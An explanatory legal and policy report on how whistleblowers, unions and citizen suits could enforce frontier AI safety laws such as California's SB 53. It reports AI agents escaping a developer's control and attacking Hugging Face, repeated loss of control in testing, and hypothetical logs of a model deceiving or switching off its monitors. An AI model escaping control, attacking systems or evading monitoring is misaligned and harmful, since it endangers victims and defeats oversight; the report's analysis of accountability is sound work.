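# Private enforcement of AI safety obligations by whistleblowers, unions and citizen suits

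## What is private enforcement, and which AI safety duties could it reach?

In private enforcement, people who are not public officials detect, report or litigate breaches of a public duty. A public duty is an obligation that a legislature imposes for the benefit of the public, such as a limit on what a factory may discharge into a river. In public enforcement, a regulator, prosecutor or attorney general (the chief legal officer of an American state) does this work. Many fields of regulation use both. For example, American environmental agencies inspect factories, and several environmental statutes let residents sue polluters.

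Since 2024, legislatures in Europe and the United States have placed safety duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. Only the state's attorney general can collect its penalties. How much employees, trade unions and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) can add to enforcement depends first on what the laws require and when a private person can step in.

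### Detecting, reporting and litigating

Enforcement involves three jobs, often done by different people: noticing a breach, telling someone with the power to act, and bringing a case. California's dispute with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is an example. In July 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) running on OpenAI's experimental models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* repeats OpenAI's account that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face, a private victim, told it days later. Outside researchers later found further incidents, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

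Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also invited anyone with information about this or similar incidents to come forward. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Much of what prompted the suit came from private parties. The state alleges that its own investigative powers have produced only a few dozen redacted communications, blog posts and material that was already public. OpenAI told NPR that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge common to every major AI lab, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

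Private actors have four legal routes into this process. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing that an employer may not legally retaliate against. A reward claim entitles an informant to a share of the money the government recovers, and in one form, the qui tam suit, the informant also brings the case in the government's name. A citizen suit is a lawsuit that a statute lets private persons bring to enforce a public duty, usually for an injunction or penalties rather than compensation. A suit under general law relies on rules not written for AI, such as negligence, public nuisance or consumer protection.

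An employee who makes a protected disclosure relies on the official who receives it, and enforcement stops if that official does nothing. A citizen suit or a general-law suit does not depend on officials, but the plaintiff must find the evidence and pay for the case. A private right of action is a person's legal right to sue over the breach of a statute, and the routes available depend largely on whether a safety law contains one.

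### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The law places further duties on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

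Most of the duties refer to "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines narrowly. As the statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets out, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

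- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, and a fall in a company's share price. It also does not cover everyday harms of AI products, such as bad medical advice to one user.

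The central duty is for large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets danger thresholds, tests models against them, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, secures its model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) and manages the risks of using models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The Act leaves the content to the company. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, notes that it prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. However, a company breaks the law if it fails to keep a commitment in its framework.

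Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, the report is little more than a product description, with the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and some other sensitive information. They must also send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.

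The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorised access to, or theft or alteration of, model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
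- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

This list covers fewer incidents than the phrase "critical safety incident" suggests. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control that injures nobody only if it involves the deception described in the fourth category or causes damage on a catastrophic scale. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face, depending on whether the agents deceived the company and how much danger that deception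 revealed.

Finally, SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bars large frontier developers from misstating their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

A large frontier developer that breaches these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The Act sets no civil penalty for smaller frontier developers, although several of the duties bind them too. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. However, a separate clause preserves rights and remedies under existing law, which might allow private persons to bring suits under general law. Employees' only right of action under the Act is for retaliation, and it covers only certain safety staff. Cities and counties cannot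 add their own rules by ordinance, because the Act overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Earlier versions of the bill would have helped private enforcers more. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, to address opponents' concerns, the Legislature removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, whistleblower protection for contractors, public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models, and a maximum penalty of $10 million. Audits and disclosures would have exposed breaches to more people, and protection for contractors would have made more of those people willing to report them.

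Private people can detect and prove violations of some of the remaining duties more easily than others. Anyone can see online that a framework is missing or that a model was released without a transparency report. Evidence of whether a company followed its framework is mostly in internal tests, meetings and logs, which employees can see but outsiders usually cannot. An unreported incident may come to light through an employee or, as with Hugging Face, through a victim. Proving a false statement requires both the public claim and the internal fact that contradicts it. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell whether the Act covers a given company, because developers do not have to disclose how much computing power they used. The Legislature seems to have foreseen this difficulty. When the state's Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions each year, it must consider whether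 people other than the developer can verify them.

Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review the reports that developers file. It "may" review those from the public but is not required to.

### New York, the European Union and voluntary promises

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law closer to California's by adopting its $500 million revenue threshold and cutting the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.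 Two differences from California's law still matter. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Large developers must also describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, according to the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The words "in detail" are not in California's law and could make a vague framework easier to challenge.

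In New York, only the attorney general can seek the RAISE Act's main penalties. The act expressly creates no private right of action, though it too preserves remedies under other law, and it has no whistleblower protections of its own. DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, will register large developers, receive incident reports from companies and the public, and fine developers $1,000 a day for missing or false registration filings. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent compliance audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

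The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more models. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models to meet documentation and copyright duties, and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, keep them secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transition until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then. The amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned later deadlines for high-risk uses of AI and did not change this timetable. Only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the duties on model providers, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide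 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that build products on someone else's model may complain to the AI Office, and a panel of independent scientists may send it alerts. The AI Act does not give private persons a right to sue a model provider for breaching these duties.

Companies have also made promises that no statute requires. In late September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia signed a "statement of principles" with President Donald Trump, under which the companies will voluntarily hold themselves to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The agreement is nonbinding, as NPR notes, so ignoring it does not in itself breach a legal duty.

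Voluntary promises can have legal consequences. In California, a promise becomes enforceable when a large developer puts it into its safety framework. A company that falsely claims to be keeping a voluntary promise about catastrophic risk may breach the ban on misleading statements, even though breaking the promise was lawful. Promises can also matter under general law. California's suit against OpenAI rests on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges in part that OpenAI assured the public of strict safeguards while failing to follow its own internal policies. Some private plaintiffs may also invoke the UCL.

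### Where private action could change a company's incentives

Economists have modelled deterrence since Gary Becker's work in the 1960s by comparing what a company gains from a breach with the penalty it can expect. For a safety duty the expected penalty is a product of five factors:

expected penalty = P(detected) × P(reported, if detected) × P(authority or court acts) × P(breach proved) × sanction

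P stands for probability, and each probability assumes that the step before it has happened. Suppose that someone detects half of all breaches, that 30% of those who detect one report it, that an authority acts on 30% of reports, and that it proves half of its cases. With the $1 million maximum under SB 53, the expected penalty is:

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × $1 million = $22,500

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. They show how quickly the expected penalty shrinks when a case has to pass through several uncertain steps. With these probabilities, about one breach in 44 ends in a penalty, so a company that cared only about the fine would expect to profit from any breach that saved it more than $22,500.

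| Factor | Illustrative value | Private actors who could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 0.5 | Employees who see tests and logs; NGOs and researchers who study published documents or test models; victims of an incident |
| Reported, if detected | 0.3 | Employees with legal protection or the prospect of a reward; unions that support members who speak up |
| Authority or court acts | 0.3 | NGOs, unions or injured people who can sue without waiting for an official |
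| Breach proved | 0.5 | Insiders who supply documents; plaintiffs who obtain internal records through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial; technical experts |
| Sanction | $1 million | Plaintiffs who win compensation or an injunction under general law |

Because the factors multiply, doubling any one doubles the expected penalty. If better protection persuaded 60% of witnesses to report instead of 30%, the expected penalty would rise to $45,000. If instead the law let NGOs sue for the same penalty, which SB 53 does not, and they took up 30% of the cases the attorney general left alone, the chance that somebody acts would rise from 0.3 to 0.51, and the expected penalty to $38,250. Both changes together would bring it to $76,500. Improving one factor achieves little when another is near zero, as when the law grants a generous right to sue but nobody outside the company learns of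 the breach.

The factors also influence one another. An engineer who reports a breach and attaches the test results raises the chances that an official takes up the case and that a court finds it proved. An anonymous tip without documents may raise neither. Well-informed insiders are therefore more valuable than they appear in the table, because one person can raise three or four of the probabilities at once.

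Private actors have the least influence over the sanction, because the legislature sets it. Even if every breach led to a maximum penalty, a developer just above the $500 million threshold would pay 0.2% of its annual revenue per violation, though several violations could add up. European fines have a much higher ceiling. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, and the same illustrative probabilities would give an expected penalty of €6.75 million. Individual penalties under general law can be small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the UCL. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, although it might well count them differently.

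The state is also seeking injunctions and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to stop testing models in a certain way could cost a developer far more than a fine, and the formula accounts for this only if the sanction includes the cost of obeying the order. The sanction would also have to include losses from customers leaving, staff departing and laws tightening after a scandal. A private actor who makes a breach public can cause some of these losses without going to court.

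## What can an outsider prove from a developer's published documents?

Publicizing a breach or proving one in court takes evidence. People outside an AI company start with its published safety framework, transparency reports and public statements. These documents can prove more about some duties than others.

### The evidence for each duty

The table lists the main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The last column shows who has the proof before any subpoena or lawsuit.

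| Duty | What would prove a breach | Who holds the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework on ten listed topics | No framework on the company's website, or one that omits a topic | Anyone |
| Follow the framework | A commitment in the text, and conduct that departs from it | Anyone has the text; staff and internal records show the conduct |
| Review the framework every year | No review took place | The company |
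| Publish material changes within 30 days, with a justification | An unexplained difference between two versions, or a change that took effect more than 30 days before publication | Anyone who kept the old version; the company for the date of the change |
| Publish a transparency report by the time of release | A released model with no report, or a report without the required summaries | Anyone |
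| Send summaries of internal-use risks to the Office of Emergency Services | No summary arrived | The company and the Office |
| Report critical safety incidents on time | An event that meets the definition, the date the developer discovered it, and the lack of a timely report | Victims and staff for the event; the company for the date; the Office for the report |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | A public statement, an internal fact that contradicts it, and signs of bad faith or unreasonableness | Anyone has the statement; the company has the rest |

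The absence of updates to a document does not prove that the developer failed to review it. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that monitors OpenAI's corporate restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework for 17 months, despite promising to review it at least once a year. But OpenAI could have reviewed the framework without changing it. The same problem arises under SB 53, which requires a yearly review but an update only "as appropriate".

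Outsiders cannot use California's public records law to find out from the Office of Emergency Services whether a company has filed a report, because the Act exempts incident reports and internal-use risk summaries from that law. From January 2027 the Office must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Readers may learn how many incidents developers reported, but not which developers reported them, and will learn nothing about unreported incidents.

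The attack on Hugging Face shows that the victim and the developer can each hold part of the evidence of an incident. Hugging Face could see the intrusion on its own servers and disclosed it on 16 July 2026, when the source was still unknown, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face then published an in-depth report, while OpenAI offered seven bullet points, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

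On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states sent OpenAI a letter that shows what Hugging Face could not know. They asked the company to preserve eleven kinds of material, including anything on when it became aware of the intrusion, on earlier intrusions by its models, and on complaints or recommendations about testing safeguards.

The 15-day reporting period starts on the date of discovery. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that it did not need to be stopped. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Only after Hugging Face announced the attack did OpenAI realise that its own models were responsible. If the episode counts as a critical safety incident, which is uncertain, the deadline depends on which of these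 events a court treats as the discovery.

A company that monitors its models less will discover fewer incidents and have less to report. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not run its monitors of models' written reasoning on the evaluations that led to the attack. In August it asked California to require monitoring while developers train and test new models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The head of an AI control company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a rule could burden smaller competitors.

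Two late amendments to SB 53 also made breaches harder to prove. The California Assembly analysis lists one that narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to events that cause actual harm, and another that exempted reasonable statements made in good faith. The narrower categories leave out many near misses, which usually only insiders see. Under the exemption, whether a false statement is a breach also depends on what the company knew and believed when it made the statement.

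### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the duty to follow a framework depended on one cell in a table. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as "High" for cybersecurity, the lower of its two danger levels, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required at that level.

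The disputed table is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One column lists the risks of each danger level, and the next lists the safeguards. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, and internal deployment means use within the company. The column sets no other condition.

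The risk column describes the danger that a model could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally, to mean that a High rating triggers the requirement. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, that internal experts had confirmed this, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

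The Midas Project's reading seems the more natural one, but OpenAI's is arguable. The safeguards column's heading, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", supports OpenAI's reading because it suggests that each safeguard answers a risk in the neighbouring column. Only the risk from a misaligned model seems to call for misalignment safeguards, and that risk comes with the autonomy condition. But OpenAI wrote one condition, large-scale internal deployment, into the safeguards cell and could have added the autonomy condition there too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary from 2025, interpreted the requirement as the Midas Project later did, but with the word "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

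The practical difference between the readings may be who bears the burden of proof. The framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims that can support a case for safety against a misaligned model. So even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI might have met the requirement by demonstrating that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act autonomously, whereas on OpenAI's reading, a critic has to show that it could.

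Neither would have been easy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks in OpenAI's tests, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack challenges run by Irregular, a security company.

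Suppose that a court adopted the Midas Project's reading and accepted that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework for the purposes of SB 53. The attorney general would still have to prove three facts:

- **The High rating.** OpenAI published it.
- **Large-scale internal deployment.** Only OpenAI knows how widely it used the model.
- **Inadequate safeguards.** OpenAI wrote in the system card that it monitored internal use asynchronously, and that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

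The watchdog's best evidence of inadequate safeguards therefore came from what OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed in its system card. If OpenAI had been less candid there, the watchdog would have had less evidence.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Nine months later it sued OpenAI under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) rather than its AI laws.

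### What graders of frameworks can and cannot score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations and reasoning, so readers can check the judgements.

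Of the 12 companies, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found in the group on every measure would have scored 54%, so methods already in use could close much of the shortfall. The difference between the combined best practices and the median company was greatest for governance, at 75% compared with 20%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

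These scores are based on what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues caution that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, that they scored the presence of commitments rather than their quality, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. A company might ignore a framework that scored well, or take precautions it never wrote down. The study predates SB 53's entry into force, and some companies have changed their documents since.

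Checking conduct requires other evidence. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, examined how an independent reviewer could assess whether a company follows its framework. They distinguish four kinds of information:

- structural, such as organisation charts and published policies;
- procedural, such as internal reports and system documentation;
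- operational, such as interviews with staff;
- technical, such as codebases and monitoring systems.

An outsider usually has only part of the structural information. The most limited review Homewood and colleagues describe would use only structural sources, while the most thorough would use all four kinds of source. Reviewers with that much access could leak sensitive information, and their work would cost the company money and take up staff time. By the time of the study, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews.

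The coalition Not For Private Gain used OpenAI's public record to check whether the company was keeping the commitments it made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025. One commitment gives a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board oversight of model development. The coalition could establish that OpenAI had not yet named a second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board, which it must do within a year of the restructuring. It could not establish whether the safety committee had any dedicated staff or knew of earlier containment failures before the attack on Hugging Face.

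In the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the committee's chair testified that it had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed. The public still does not know which models were involved or why the committee wanted the delays.

### Does SB 53 reward vague frameworks?

SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework promises. Critics can argue that this encourages vagueness, because every precise promise creates a possible violation. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies qualify important actions, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". They concluded that vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

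The deterrence formula gives a rough estimate of this reward. In the earlier example, a breach had an expected penalty of $22,500 when the chance of proof was 0.5. If vague wording cut that chance to 0.1, the expected penalty would fall to $4,500. The $18,000 saving is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Bad publicity and suits under general law probably give it stronger reasons to avoid precise promises.

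OpenAI's later conduct is consistent with the critics' argument. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework leaves out the Preparedness Framework's promise to stop developing a model that reaches "Critical", the higher danger level. It also provides only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, and it applies largely to models released outside the company. The coalition did not show that OpenAI wrote the new framework to escape liability. But if only that framework is binding under SB 53, breaking one of the older document's stronger promises would not in itself bring a penalty. The new framework's narrow scope could also put OpenAI in breach of SB 53, which requires a framework to cover risks from internal use.

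Vague wording mattered again after the attack on Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several safety advocates argued the models involved had reached the Critical level. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought the models met this criterion on a plain reading, but conceded that the attack might not have involved flaws of every severity. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating.

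Defenders of published frameworks can reply that even a loose commitment gives outsiders a fixed text to hold a company to. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports them. To defend its reading in February, OpenAI had to state publicly that a High-rated model needs misalignment safeguards once it has long-range autonomy. In July, its models reportedly operated independently for days. Although the text was no clearer by then, OpenAI's explanation of it had left the company fewer defenses. When Johnston asked where the safeguards were, OpenAI could no longer give its February answer.

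Published thresholds can also influence a company without a lawsuit. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had not taken part in the attack. OpenAI cited the definition in its Preparedness Framework in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. The attack and the investigations that followed may have had as much influence as the framework. The pause was narrower than the framework's promise to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, and anyone could see this by comparing the two documents.

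A fixed text therefore helps outsiders ask precise questions and notice when a company changes its answer, but it helps much less with proof. Even if OpenAI had written the disputed cell unambiguously, the Midas Project would not have known how widely OpenAI's staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers could turn a framework into a list of specific controls and check whether the company has implemented each one. That would make vague promises easier to test, but only for reviewers who are given access by the company.

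## What do trade secrecy and confidentiality rules keep out of view?

The law usually allows a company to keep outsiders away from its tests, meetings and logs. Trade secret law protects much of this material, SB 53 lets developers withhold some of it from the public, and employees typically sign contracts that forbid them to disclose it. But these rules have limits, some of which exist to let evidence of lawbreaking reach the authorities.

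### What counts as a trade secret

Under both California law and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), information is a trade secret if it has economic value because it is not generally known and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Companies do not register trade secrets as they do patents. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) points out that often nobody tests a claim until it reaches a court. Until then, a company has an incentive to treat anything that might qualify as if it did.

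Virtually any information can pass the test. Hattingh's examples include a model's architecture and training data, research ideas, and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability could count, if revealing it would cost the company its lead. The evidence needed to show a breach of SB 53 can therefore qualify too:

- **Evaluation results** can reveal how capable an unreleased model is and how the developer measures it. Hattingh imagines an efficient new test that a competitor could copy after learning only its basic premise, in which case the developer might withhold the entire procedure.
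- **Internal risk assessments** may discuss product plans, known weaknesses and safeguards that failed, all of which could save a competitor time.
- **Incident logs** can contain prompts, the layout of internal systems and details of how a company monitors its models.

OpenAI cannot claim the test results in its GPT-5.3-Codex system card as trade secrets because it has published them, but the transcripts of those tests may still qualify. Companies also have more difficulty claiming information whose release would only embarrass them or expose them to a fine. A log entry recording that a model switched off its monitor on 3 May gives competitors little they can use, but the next entry, describing the flaw that let the model do it, might be valuable to them. Anyone who wants to disclose such a log has to guess which lines a court would protect.

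### What SB 53 lets developers withhold

A developer publishing a safety framework or transparency report may redact information where "necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets", its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. According to the text in AGORA, the developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

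The attorney general can use the word "necessary" to argue against excessive redactions, because a large developer that publishes a non-compliant document faces a penalty. But the Act has no procedure for contesting redactions. Shortly before SB 53 became law, Hattingh compared four state bills and found that only California's did not let the attorney general request the unredacted document. The final Act doesn't either, so the attorney general must rely on general investigative powers, such as the subpoena served on OpenAI. Members of the public can petition for a challenge to a company's secrecy claim under federal rules on hazardous chemicals, but SB 53 gives them no equivalent.

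Developers may seldom need to redact anything, because a transparency report need only contain "summaries" of risk assessments and their results. A company can leave out a worrying test transcript. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

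Martinez (2025) notes that developers may redact only the documents they publish, not the incident reports and internal-use risk summaries they send to the Office of Emergency Services. Martinez sees this as a problem for developers, because they often hold other companies' proprietary information under agreements that forbid disclosure. Even for published documents, the Act mentions only the developer's own trade secrets. A developer that wanted to redact an outside evaluator's secret test method would probably have to argue that trade secret law requires it.

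The Act exempts developers' filings to the state and reports from covered employees from the California Public Records Act. The Office must restrict access to internal-use reports to "personnel with a specific need to know the information". The Office and the attorney general may share incident reports and employees' reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security when doing so. The Legislature explained that such documents may contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

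### The limits of confidentiality agreements

A confidentiality agreement can cover information that is not a trade secret, and an employee who breaks one risks dismissal and a lawsuit. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity if they criticised the company. Employers can also get court orders quickly. In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California restrained Xuechen Li, a former engineer whom xAI accused of taking trade secrets, and allowed the company to start collecting evidence early. Li was not a whistleblower, but an employer could seek the same remedies against a whistleblower whose disclosure the law does not protect.

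The DTSA gives the broadest protection. It grants immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law to anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers court filings made under seal. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees, and the suspected violation can be of any law, including SB 53. If an employer leaves notice of the immunity out of its confidentiality agreements, it cannot recover exemplary damages or legal fees under the DTSA from an employee who did not receive the notice.

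The immunity does not bar claims for breach of contract or excuse unlawful access, such as breaking into a restricted folder. An employee may also have to prove, after being sued, that the immunity applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company employee had given company documents to his lawyer and said he was reporting wrongdoing. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's trade-secret claim at the outset because it did not yet have the facts to decide whether the immunity applied.

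The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has a narrower rule that restricts confidentiality agreements more strongly. Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form that threatened employees with discipline if they discussed internal investigations without the legal department's approval, although the SEC knew of no employee whom the form had silenced. The rule would help an AI company's employee only if the information pointed to a securities violation, such as falsely telling investors that the company had never lost control of a model, and not just to a failure to report an incident to California.

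SB 53 separately bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that "prevents a covered employee from disclosing" certain information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

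This list of recipients omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports. Another clause probably fills this gap. It bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making disclosures protected under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports to government agencies. But section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets, so a developer could argue that its contract may still forbid employees from sending the Office a log containing technical secrets.

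### An engineer with an unreported incident

Suppose an engineer on the safety team of a large frontier developer in California reads, as part of her job, an internal log of a model deceiving the company's monitoring system during ordinary use and coming close to launching a major cyberattack. She believes that this was a critical safety incident and that the company missed the 15-day deadline for reporting it. She cannot check this with a public-records request, but the law requires only that she have reasonable cause for her belief. She considers sending the log to one of four recipients.

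| Recipient | Does the DTSA protect her from trade-secret claims? | Does SB 53 override her confidentiality agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Yes, if she reports in confidence and solely to report the suspected breach | Yes |
| Her lawyer | Yes, on the same conditions | Not expressly |
| Private evaluator | Probably not | No |
| Journalist | No | No |

The attorney general is the safest recipient for the whistleblower's report. The whistleblower should still send only the entries that bear on the incident, because neither law clearly protects her if she copies unrelated material. If she worked on servers rather than safety, she would probably not be a covered employee. She would keep the DTSA's immunity but would depend on section 1102.5 to protect her job, and that section's trade-secret exception would give the company an argument for dismissing her. Even if her report is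 protected, the attorney general may do nothing, and the public may then never learn of the incident because the report is also exempt from public-records requests.

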